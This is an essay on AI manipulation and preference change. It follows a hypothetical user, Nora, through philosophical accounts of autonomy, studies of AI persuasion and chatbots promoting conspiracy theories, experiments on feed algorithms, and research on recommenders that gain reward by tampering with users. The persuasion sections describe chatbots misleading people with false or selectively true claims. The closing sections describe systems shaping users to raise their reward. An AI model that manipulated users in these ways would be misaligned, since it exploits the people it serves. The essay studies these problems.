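The account by Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, fits Iago well. Noggle holds that beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the decision. To manipulate someone is to try to make her mental states fall short of these standards. This covers lying and much else, such as provoking groundless jealousy. It doesn't cover a teenager who nags for a new phone until his father gives in, because the father has no false beliefs or misplaced emotions and is only tired of hearing about the phone.

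The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar hold that manipulation can be entirely open. They think it is enough to undermine someone's ability to choose in ways that advance her goals, for instance by preying on her emotions, passing whims or biases. Many biases, such as the one that makes £9.99 seem much less than £10, are just as strong in people who know about them. Their account handles the case of the mother at Christmas, but it may also imply that a café manipulates its customers by putting cakes beside the till. The customers know why the cakes are there, and some who are on diets buy one anyway. Benn and Lazar could reply that this manipulation is trivial, since they consider manipulation graver the better it works and the worse the choice it leads to. That reply is sensible, but it means that how much a change should trouble anyone no longer depends on the route alone.

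The accounts also disagree about the ratings version of Nora's year, in which training had made the assistant warmer about promotions than about birthday parties.

| What makes an influence manipulative | Mother at Christmas | Ratings version |
|---|---|---|
| It is hidden and exploits a weakness | No, the daughter sees it | Hidden, but nobody set out to exploit anything |
| It doesn't engage reflection enough | Probably | Probably, since a warm tone is no reason to prefer work |
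| It produces faulty mental states | Yes, if the guilt is out of proportion | Yes, if the praise drew too much of her attention to work |
| It undermines her ability to pursue her goals | Yes, if she had better plans | Yes by her January goals, no by her December ones |

Even the "yes" in the third row depends on a point that supporters of that account dispute. Some say a manipulator must regard the mental state as faulty, while others say it only has to be faulty in fact. Human manipulators usually meet both conditions. But nobody at the company thought Nora was paying too much attention to work, and it isn't clear that the assistant had any view on this.

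### How Beth came to love her work

Some philosophers of autonomy think that whether a value is a person's own depends on how she came to have it, even if nobody is to blame for the change. In a thought experiment from the 1990s, Alfred Mele describes two equally gifted philosophers. Ann works all hours, which she came to value over many years. Beth has other interests and publishes less. Their dean wants more from Beth, so he hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values without her knowledge. Beth is now as devoted as Ann and, when she reflects on it, just as content. Mele concludes that their histories must explain why Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's isn't, because their present outlooks don't. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life and left her unable to shed the new values, and she hadn't arranged this herself.

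Nora ended up much like Beth, but by a different route. She read every reply and could have dismissed any of them, and she might still be able to care less about work if she tried. By Mele's standard, she probably remains autonomous even in the ratings version. His conditions describe something close to brainwashing, and a year of advice will rarely meet them.

John Christman's test is easier to fail. In his original version, from 1991, a desire is someone's own if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it, so long as nothing was impairing her reflection at the time. A woman who resisted for years when her parents made her practise the piano, but now loves to play, is a problem for this version. Christman later replaced resistance with alienation, so that a desire is someone's own if she wouldn't feel it was foreign to her after thinking hard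 about it, knowing how she came by it. Under this version, the pianist's desire to play counts as her own.

Someone could try this with Nora in December by showing her the year's replies sorted by warmth and explaining how the ratings produced them. She might say that she had needed the push, or she might feel that the ambition had never been hers. But as with her December permission for flattery, the year may have shaped her answer. Christman excludes impaired reflection, but applying that condition requires knowing whether a year of warm replies impairs reflection, which is a large part of what the test was meant to determine.

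Ammann, a researcher in AI alignment, applies the historical approach to AI systems. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect them. Developers can therefore go wrong by building systems that cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones.

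Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change by how it happened, not by whether the new values are good. Her examples all involve people who come to love jazz. One man, much like Callard's music student, keeps going to concerts until he hears what his friend hears. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Ammann suggests that the two cases differ in how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. In a third case, someone's video feed fills up with jazz, and they are obsessed within weeks. Ammann finds this case mixed because nobody forced the viewer to watch, but the feed served a company's interests and may have weakened the viewer's ability to stop.

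The man at the concerts shows a gap in the route view as first stated. Nobody argued him into loving jazz, and no argument could have. He used his judgment earlier, when he decided what to expose himself to. The route view therefore has to count changes that a person steers as the person's own, along with changes that reasons produce. Otherwise, it would imply that most people's tastes in music are not their own.

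Ammann's test has hard cases too. A patient who takes psilocybin in therapy can't stop the process for several hours, even if she chose it carefully. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy will sometimes rule out good changes, but thinks that giving it up would risk much worse. Nora, by contrast, could have stopped at any time by closing the app. But the power to stop protects people only if they can see roughly where they are going, and as a drifter she did not.

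### What an outsider could check

Most of these accounts depend on what somebody meant or understood, which a regulator or a worried user may be unable to find out. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) looked for versions of these ideas that could apply to a machine. They found that definitions of manipulation draw on four features and reviewed proposals for measuring each.

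| Feature | What it means for an AI system | A possible test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people raises the reward it gets in training | Map what causes what, and look for a path from its actions through the person to its reward | Details of the training |
| Intent | It acts as though planning for the effect on its objective | Change the situation so that the influence no longer pays, and see whether its behaviour adapts | Control over the system, ideally with a view of its internal workings |
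| Covertness | The person doesn't know how it is trying to change her | Ask her, or see how well she can predict its behaviour | Willing users |
| Harm | She would have been better off without its action | Compare her with similar people it didn't influence | A comparison group and a standard of "better off" |

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to separate a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a single odd reply that a system tries out during training. Incentives alone aren't enough to make this distinction, because a system may never learn to exploit the incentives it has, and an untrained one could in principle manipulate someone by chance. They don't mean that the system has a mind or that its designers are free of responsibility.

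Without the company's help, an outsider can learn more about covertness than about harm, incentive or intent, but this evidence is limited. Users can be wrong about how a system works, and they tend to say yes when asked whether it changed them. For harm, a comparison group can show how much the system changed users, but not whether the change was bad. Most evidence of incentive is in the company's internal documents. Intent may be unclear even to the company, because designers don't fully understand their own models and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent.

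In the ratings version, an outsider could detect the tilt, which Nora couldn't see from her own conversations. The outsider could send the assistant a thousand messages about promotions and a thousand similar ones about parties, then compare the warmth of the replies. The comparison wouldn't show why the tilt was there, or whether anyone gained when it changed Nora.

### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

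If the route matters, conversations that persuade by giving information should be the safe kind. AI also excels at them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI model or a human who was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The typical chat lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

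Ordinary members of the public moved people 4.7 points further than a chat about something unrelated. Elite debaters moved people 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them about 14. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them, and see what it would have written in their place, made no clear difference.

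Limiting the AI to human message length and speed did close the gap. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all human and AI conditions, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people moved. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

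On the route view, persuasion gives a person reasons she can weigh and reject. Participants received 37 claims in 14 minutes. Checking them all at two minutes each would have taken an hour and a quarter, and participants evidently weren't checking. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also associated with the feeling of having learned a lot as closely as accurate ones were.

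Whether this still counts as giving reasons depends on why the number of claims matters, and the data fit several explanations. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. In both cases people are responding to reasons, however hurriedly. But people may also take the number of claims itself as a sign that the case is strong. The content would then hardly matter, and the information would work more like the candidate's suit.

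One finding counts mildly against the thick-file explanation. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so if participants had thought less carefully about the AI's long messages than about the human debaters' short ones, the AI would probably have lost a larger share of its effect over time. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the debaters' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the debaters had.

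A defender of the AI could point out that people can trust a speaker without having their judgment bypassed. Patients rarely check what a doctor tells them, but their trust is reasonable because doctors are mostly reliable and their profession can punish them when they aren't. The patients used their judgment in choosing whom to believe. But when listeners can't tell an AI's true claims from its false ones, whoever trained and instructed it determines whether they receive reasons or only the appearance of them. Nora was in a better position in the evidence version of her case, because she had months to check the figures and did check several.

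### One method for truth and falsehood

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the speaker isn't reliable. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

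| Chatbot | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| As released | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two rows, the chatbot moved people about equally far in either direction. A test based only on size can't tell a person who moved 12 points towards the truth from one who moved 12 points away from it. A cap at 40 points would have blocked more than twice as many corrections as deceptions in the first experiment, where 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least that far, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

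People's opinion of the chatbot was no better as a guide. In the first two experiments, participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger than the other participants did and found the chatbot less adversarial. They had picked theories they half believed, so the chatbot was agreeing with them.

Telling the chatbot to be accurate cut its promotion of conspiracies by roughly two-thirds and left its debunking about as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the chatbot didn't, and it often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did try to promote the theory, it was still less persuasive than before. In a later test of four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief in the theories by between 16 and 23 points when told to, whereas GPT-5.2 mostly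 refused and lowered belief by 14 points.

These results challenge the view that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. After the experiment, participants whom the chatbot had misled learned in a second conversation which of its claims were false. In the first experiment, their belief then fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. Their capacity to weigh reasons seems to have worked throughout, but on false information. A more pessimistic reading is that they believed whichever chatbot had spoken last, since the correction used the same method as the deception. People can be misled even when they use their judgment, so the route view has to consider the quality of the reasons they are given as well as whether their reasoning is engaged.

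Requiring each reason to be true doesn't fully solve the problem. The chatbot limited to accurate arguments still raised belief by 4.6 points. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points, close to the average. Costello and colleagues think the chatbot was paltering, or using true statements to mislead. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep another person off a plane tells him about real recent crashes.

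### A year of true reasons for one side

A patient assistant could do to Nora over a year what the talk of plane crashes does in a minute, and without saying anything false. Suppose 100 facts bear on whether she should put work first. Fifty favour work and fifty favour friends, and each favours its side by odds of 1.1 to 1. Someone who starts undecided and learns all of them will end undecided. Nora's assistant tells her one fact a week for 50 weeks, always from the half that favours work. She checks each fact, finds it true, and gives it exactly the weight it deserves. By December she thinks the odds that work should come first are

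1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 to 1.

The assistant never lied to her, pressured her or played on her emotions, and she reasoned well every week. If we apply the route view to each message separately, it implies that the result is entirely her own. Yet most people would feel that something had gone wrong. Over a year of acting on those odds, her habits and tastes would probably change too.

One reply is that this is manipulation after all, because the assistant misled Nora by omission, much as the man with the plane crashes misled his friend. It never mentioned how it chose the facts, and she was mistaken about that. If she had known that it passed on only facts in favour of work, 50 of them should barely have moved her, since a determined advocate could have found 50 for either side. This reply seems right if somebody chose the facts to have this effect. It is less convincing if the facts were one-sided because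 of what Nora asked. People who worry about work ask about it, and an assistant that honestly answers 50 questions about promotions will give her 50 facts about promotions. She would then have some reason to wish she had asked about other things, but hardly any reason to complain about the assistant. The ratings version falls somewhere in between, since the selection came from training and nobody planned the result.

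Another reply is that people often hear one-sided reasons in ordinary life. A union organiser, a vicar or a vegan sister may spend years giving someone the case for one side, and few people would say that this remakes her without her consent. But people know that a union organiser argues for one side, and they can expect to hear the employer's case too. Nora, however, went to the assistant for advice. A house buyer expects the seller's agent to emphasise the garden, but if the surveyor she hired mentions only the garden, he has failed her. An assistant that people consult as an adviser has the same duties as the surveyor, and those duties are stronger if they consult nobody else.

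The sterner reply, that Nora should have looked after herself, has some force. She could have typed "what's the case against?" in any of those 50 weeks and had an answer in seconds, which is more than a reader of a partisan newspaper can do. But the reply depends on her having had some reason to suspect an imbalance. If participants in the persuasion experiments couldn't tell false statements from true ones on the screen in front of them, it is a lot to expect Nora to notice facts that never appeared.

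The route view can survive this objection if the route includes how the reasons were selected over the whole year, as well as how each one reached Nora. It then needs a standard for fair selection. One standard is whether the assistant would have selected different reasons if the facts had been different. This is better than requiring equal time, since a doctor needn't give equal time to the case for smoking. In the evidence version, the assistant would have told Nora if the pay data had shown that people in her field were often promoted at fifty. In the one-sided version, it would have kept quiet about that and found something else to say. By this standard, a person can hear mostly one side and still be treated fairly, provided the other side was weak and she would have heard it had it been stronger.

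Unlike intent, an outsider could test whether the advice depends on the user's circumstances. She could write to the assistant as two invented users who differ only in their circumstances, one with debts and an offer of promotion, the other with ample savings and a friend who is seriously ill. If the assistant gives both the same encouragement to work harder, its advice doesn't depend on those circumstances.

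The standard applies to what the assistant did. To find out how the year changed her, Nora could use the same test as for corrected pay figures. She would hear the 50 missing facts, which should return her odds to even, and see whether she still chooses work by the same margin.

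## Habit and recommendation: change without argument

In the version of Nora's year where she changes through habit, telling her the 50 facts she missed would do little, because no argument persuaded her in the first place. Recommendation feeds also influence people mostly without argument, even if individual posts make arguments.

What people want can change in this way through at least four mechanisms.

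| Mechanism | How it might work on Nora | What changes first | Could she notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure | She sees career videos so often that she comes to like them | A taste | She could notice the liking but hardly its cause |
| Narrowed options | The assistant suggests three plans for Saturday, none with her friends | Behaviour | Yes, if she asks herself what is missing |
| Anchored ratings | An app predicts that she will give a work retreat 4.5 stars, and she rates it higher than she otherwise would | What she says she likes | She sees the number but probably not its pull |
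| Habit | Her morning coffee prompts her to open the planner, and a tidy list is its own reward | Behaviour, and later perhaps a taste | Yes, especially if she looks back |

None of these changes a value directly. Nora could watch career videos every night and still think a friend in trouble comes first. Her values might shift later to match what she keeps doing, but that would be a further change.

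### Familiar things and missing things

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people rated nonsense words and strangers' faces more favourably the more often they had seen them. Later experiments found the same effect with shapes shown too briefly to recognise. This changes people's taste without relying on a false belief that could be corrected. Someone who has heard a song forty times may notice that she likes it more, but can't tell how much of her liking comes from the repetition.

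Narrowing a person's options doesn't necessarily change her tastes. Nora may pick one of the assistant's three plans for Saturday and still prefer an evening with friends, which wasn't on the list. Recommenders can also widen a person's options. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues cite an estimate that about two-thirds of the films people rented from Netflix were ones they might never have considered without a recommendation. To find out whether narrowing has changed someone's tastes, one has to restore the missing options and see what she chooses.

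*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median American Facebook user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those with opposing politics. In an experiment with 23,377 users, the researchers moved like-minded sources down the feeds of a random half for three months around the 2020 presidential election. This cut those sources' share of what that half saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. More of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning than from opposing ones.

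These users reacted to fewer like-minded posts overall because they saw fewer, but they evidently still preferred them. When such a post did appear, they were more likely than people with ordinary feeds to click on it, like it or comment on it. They were also less likely to react to any given post from the other side.

Their opinions didn't measurably change either. The researchers checked eight measures, including how extreme people's views were and how they felt about each party, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

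### A number to start from

Many shops and streaming services show customers a prediction of how much they will like something. In the first of their three laboratory experiments, Adomavicius and colleagues had 206 people watch the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rate it from 1 to 5 stars. Most participants also read a prediction that they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, which the researchers had made up but attributed to a recommender system.

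| When people saw the prediction | Average rating after "1.5" | Average rating after "4.5" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from a system in "early stages of development" | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars on average. The timing of the prediction made no significant difference, even though a prediction shown after the episode can't affect how funny the jokes seem during it. The researchers concluded that the prediction probably influences people while they are deciding on a rating. If so, it changes what they say they like and perhaps how they remember the episode, but not how much they enjoyed watching it.

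When the researchers described the system as tentative, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. A warning may therefore protect people, though perhaps not completely, because those who read "1.5" from the tentative system still gave the episode 2.83 stars, well below the rating from people who saw no number. Each group had only about 30 people.

The other two experiments distorted a real recommender's predictions. In one, 197 people watched television shows, and their ratings were about half a star higher after a prediction 1.5 stars too high than after one 1.5 stars too low. In the other, 61 people rated jokes, and each star of distortion moved their ratings by 0.35 stars on average. The published version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), treats these ratings as preferences that people construct when asked, which would explain why a number on the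 screen can affect them.

The ratings then go back into the system as data, and Adomavicius and colleagues ask how far repeated bias could move someone. Suppose Nora's liking for office parties stays at 3 stars, and an app always predicts one star more than her last rating. Suppose also that each star the prediction is above her actual liking raises her rating by 0.35. The app first shows 4, and she answers 3.35. It then shows 4.35, and she answers 3.47. Her ratings level off at about 3.54 because her actual liking stays at 3. They would go higher if rating the parties 3.5 also made her like them more. None of the three experiments followed people long enough to test that.

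### Habits people can see coming

In a habit, a cue prompts an act that brings a reward, and the reward strengthens the link between the cue and the act. Eventually the cue may prompt the act even when the person no longer cares much about the reward. Waking up is one such cue. In an American experiment on phone use, over 70% of participants said they often or always checked their phones immediately after waking.

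That experiment, reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), separated habit from weak self-control. In the paper, habit formation means that using something today increases a person's demand for it tomorrow, while a self-control problem means that she uses it more than she would have chosen in advance. About 2,000 adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

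To measure habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. So using the apps less had made people want them less. But most of the reduction disappeared within six weeks of the payments ending, which suggests that something besides habit was drawing people back, such as enjoyment, boredom or friends who were still posting.

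Being able to notice a habit protects people less than it seems to. Before the payments began, participants predicted fairly accurately how much less they would use the apps after the payments ended. Someone who acts on that knowledge would start cutting down as soon as she hears about the payments, because starting early makes the later cuts easier. The participants heard three weeks ahead but barely changed their use. Their response was 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take full account of the habit.

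To measure self-control, the researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Using their model, the researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day in the long run, or 31%, because extra scrolling one day increases demand the next day.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) return to these results in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, and point out that habit alone doesn't necessarily make people worse off, since it can reflect learning. Participants also differed widely. About 42% didn't want to change their phone use, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of daily use in 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes in 13%. The participants had volunteered through advertisements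 on Facebook and Instagram, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so common in feeds.

### Turning a feed's algorithm off and on

If a feed's algorithm had changed users' politics, removing the algorithm might reverse the change. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the two parties didn't change significantly.

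However, the comparison group's feed changed during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment ran on the same dates, so it probably had the same problem.

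Switching an algorithm off also can't show what happened when people first began using it. On X, formerly Twitter, users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so researchers could test switching the algorithm on as well as off without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers compared those who had to switch with those who kept the feed they already used.

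| Difference from people who didn't switch, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

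The differences in the first column are statistically significant, but those in the second are not. Across all the questions on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on made people's views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching it off moved them by 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one. The conservative shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

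Gauthier and colleagues attribute the unequal effects to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. It showed them more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and some users began following conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so those activists' posts would still appear after the user switched the algorithm off. Among participants who let the researchers record their feeds, those who had switched to the algorithm would have seen about 60% more posts by conservative accounts on their chronological feeds than those who hadn't.

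No participant went through both switches, though. The researchers infer that the effect lasts by comparing two groups that had chosen different feeds beforehand. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they like to control what they see. A stronger test would be to switch the algorithm on for a random group of people who had never used it, then switch it off for half of them.

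If the researchers' explanation is right, the algorithm had a lasting effect, but it might have changed the user's list of followed accounts more than the user. Suppose a man on X turns against aid to Ukraine after seven weeks of the algorithm. He then switches it off but still opposes aid while reading the activists he now follows. Those accounts are part of what changed his mind, so his opinion hasn't yet outlasted its cause. If he unfollowed them and still held the opinion six months later, the algorithm would have changed him. If the opinion faded, the algorithm would have changed his surroundings, as happened to Nora when her friends stopped inviting her. He might reasonably object either way, but he could unfollow the accounts more easily than Nora could get her friends back.

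### Two readings of small effects

One reading of these experiments is that feeds mostly serve existing tastes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading with four YouTube experiments. According to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, by CSSLab, the University of Pennsylvania lab involved, about 9,000 people watched videos on gun control or the minimum wage on a copy of the site. In three of the experiments, participants started with one video and then chose from recommendations. Some got recommendations that leaned towards the politics of the video they had just watched, and others got an even balance. The fourth showed people a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos.

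The recommendations had little effect on what people watched or believed, though conservatives moved slightly to the right. With either kind of recommendation, people tended to choose videos that matched their politics. Similarly, Facebook users in Nyhan and colleagues' study reacted more eagerly to the like-minded posts that remained.

Alternatively, short experiments on people who have used feeds for years may miss slow change. Viewers in the YouTube experiments watched for 23 minutes on average. In an earlier version of that paper, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design can't measure how years of Facebook use had already affected people. For ethical reasons, they also reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and an increase might have had a larger effect.

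Suppose a feed shifts its users by 0.01 standard deviations a month. An experiment that stopped this for three months would find a difference of 0.03, and seven of the eight estimates in the Facebook experiment were no larger than that. If none of the shift faded, it would reach 0.6 after five years, enough to move someone from the median to about the 73rd percentile. If a fifth of the accumulated shift wore off each month, it would level off at 0.05, where each month's gain equals its loss, and would be only slightly larger after five years than after one.

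So the two readings differ largely over how fast the effects of a feed fade. The effects of a single persuasive conversation mostly disappear within months, and the phone users who had cut down had mostly returned to their old habits within six weeks. On the other hand, a person who follows an account on X keeps getting its posts until she unfollows it, so its influence is continually renewed. A daily habit would be renewed in the same way.

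Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that effects depended on how long someone had been on Facebook. That counts slightly against the idea that long-time users had already changed as much as they would, but by 2020 there were probably few new users to compare them with. Some effects can also appear within ten days. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign, moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down. According to Science Media Centre Spain, polarisation rose or fell with exposure to such posts. A feed that serves existing tastes on average can therefore still change people when someone alters what it favours.

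The first reading fits the evidence on party loyalty better, since neither the Meta experiments nor the X experiment changed it. Opinions on current issues are less settled, and the X experiment shifted them in seven weeks. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows.

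We can't learn much from these experiments about a preference like Nora's, between friends and work. People hear about politics from many sources and are used to defending their side, but few take sides on how to spend a Thursday evening. A preference like hers might change more easily than party loyalty, or friends who call to ask where she is might protect it.

Tracking what people watch also can't show whether a recommender has changed their tastes. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi and Watts, 2024) separates the recommender's influence from the user's intentions by comparing bots that copy real people's viewing with bots that choose videos by fixed rules. This gives a baseline for what a person would have watched. But bots have no tastes, so they can't show whether a year of watching would have changed a person's.

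### An easy way out

One test of a habit is whether the person would keep it after seeing how it formed and being offered an easy way out. A chart of Nora's year could show her that she gave the assistant her work tasks in January, that work filled most of her planned hours by April, and that dinners with friends fell from eight a month to two. The assistant could then offer a setting that keeps two evenings a week free of work. If she understands the chart and still fills those evenings with work, the habit fits her present preferences. If she is relieved to have them back, the assistant had changed her behavior more than her preferences.

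The limits in the phone experiment come closest to a large trial of this test. Setting a limit was optional, but 78% of the people with access to the tool set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access. But they cut their use by only 16%, so they kept most of the habit and rejected part of it. For this test, asking people how much of a habit they would keep is more informative than asking whether they would keep it at all.

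The same experiment shows that an easy exit has to be designed carefully. Most phones come with limits that people can override immediately, which doesn't help someone who struggles to resist temptation in the moment. In the experiment, changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most limits couldn't be overridden immediately. The surveys also helped participants set limits that matched the screen time they considered ideal. Allcott and colleagues think the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance. A switch three menus deep in an app's settings would therefore be a poor test, because people who leave it alone may never have got round to changing it.

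Inertia can also mislead in the other direction, since Nora might keep her evenings free only because that is the new default. It would be better to let her live with free evenings for six weeks and then ask her to choose, with neither arrangement as the default. By then some of the old habit should have worn off, and she would remember both arrangements well enough to compare them. If she would have kept whichever arrangement she was already in, she has no strong preference, and whoever sets the default is deciding how she spends her evenings.

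A person leaving a habit also needs something else to do. If Nora's friends have stopped inviting her, she may spend her two free evenings alone and go back to work because she has nothing better to do. She would first have to call a few of them and give them time to call back.

This test works best where behaviour has moved further than taste, as it can with habits and narrowed options. Anchored ratings can be checked in a similar way, by hiding the predictions and asking people to rate the items again. The test works worst for repeated exposure. Someone who has come to love career videos because she has seen so many will probably keep watching after she learns why she loves them, just as Frankfurt's willing addict would turn down the cure. Her choice shows that the taste is now real, but whether it came about in a way she would accept depends on what she had said, before the videos began,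 about how she may be changed.

Who designs the process for leaving also matters. A company that earns more when people keep using its app could make leaving tedious, even if it is simple in principle, and then cite everyone who stayed as proof that they wanted to stay.

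## When a system gains by changing its user

A company has to decide to make its app tedious to leave, but its training methods may reward a system for changing people even if nobody at the company wants that. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A system's reward depends on how its users react.
2. What the system does can change its users, and so change how they react later.
3. Training counts those later reactions when it scores what the system did earlier.

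If all three are true, the policy that scores best may be one that changes the users. This happens only if changed users yield enough extra reward to make up for any reward lost in changing them. If Nora would rate her assistant's replies just as highly whether she put friends or work first, training would not favour changing her priorities.

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning might choose posts for their long-term effect on the reader as well as for her current interests. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) traces this worry to computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The paper defines user tampering as a system changing its users' preferences because changed users give it more reward.

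### Learners that don't look ahead

An obvious precaution is to train the system to optimize only for the next click, so that the third premise doesn't hold. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that this precaution can fail even if nobody changes the reward.

A recommender that scores well by predicting what people will click can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Users as a group become easier to predict if their interests change or if the unpredictable ones leave, but only a change in interests changes any individual user. If a news site drives away its moderate readers, its data will look as though its readers had grown more extreme, even if no reader's views have changed.

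Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the training method would detect it given enough practice, and hidden if not. It is pursued if the system behaves that way. A recommender trained only on the next click might get many more clicks if it changed people, but its training never links today's post to next month's clicks, so the incentive stays hidden.

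A small game tests what might reveal that a system gains by changing its user. In each round, a program can take or invest, and its reward depends on what it did the round before.

| Previous round | Reward for taking now | Reward for investing now |
|---|---|---|
| It took | −0.5 | −1 |
| It invested | 0.5 | 0 |

Taking always earns half a point more than investing in the current round. But a program that always takes gets −0.5 every round, while one that always invests gets 0. A learner that counts only the present reward should take, and learners given ordinary training almost always did.

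The researchers then added an outer loop, a common technique that trains many copies at once and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each copy still learned only from its present reward, but selection among the copies rewarded looking ahead. Copies that happened to invest were in a better position when the scores came in, so the loop kept and duplicated them, and large populations often ended up investing.

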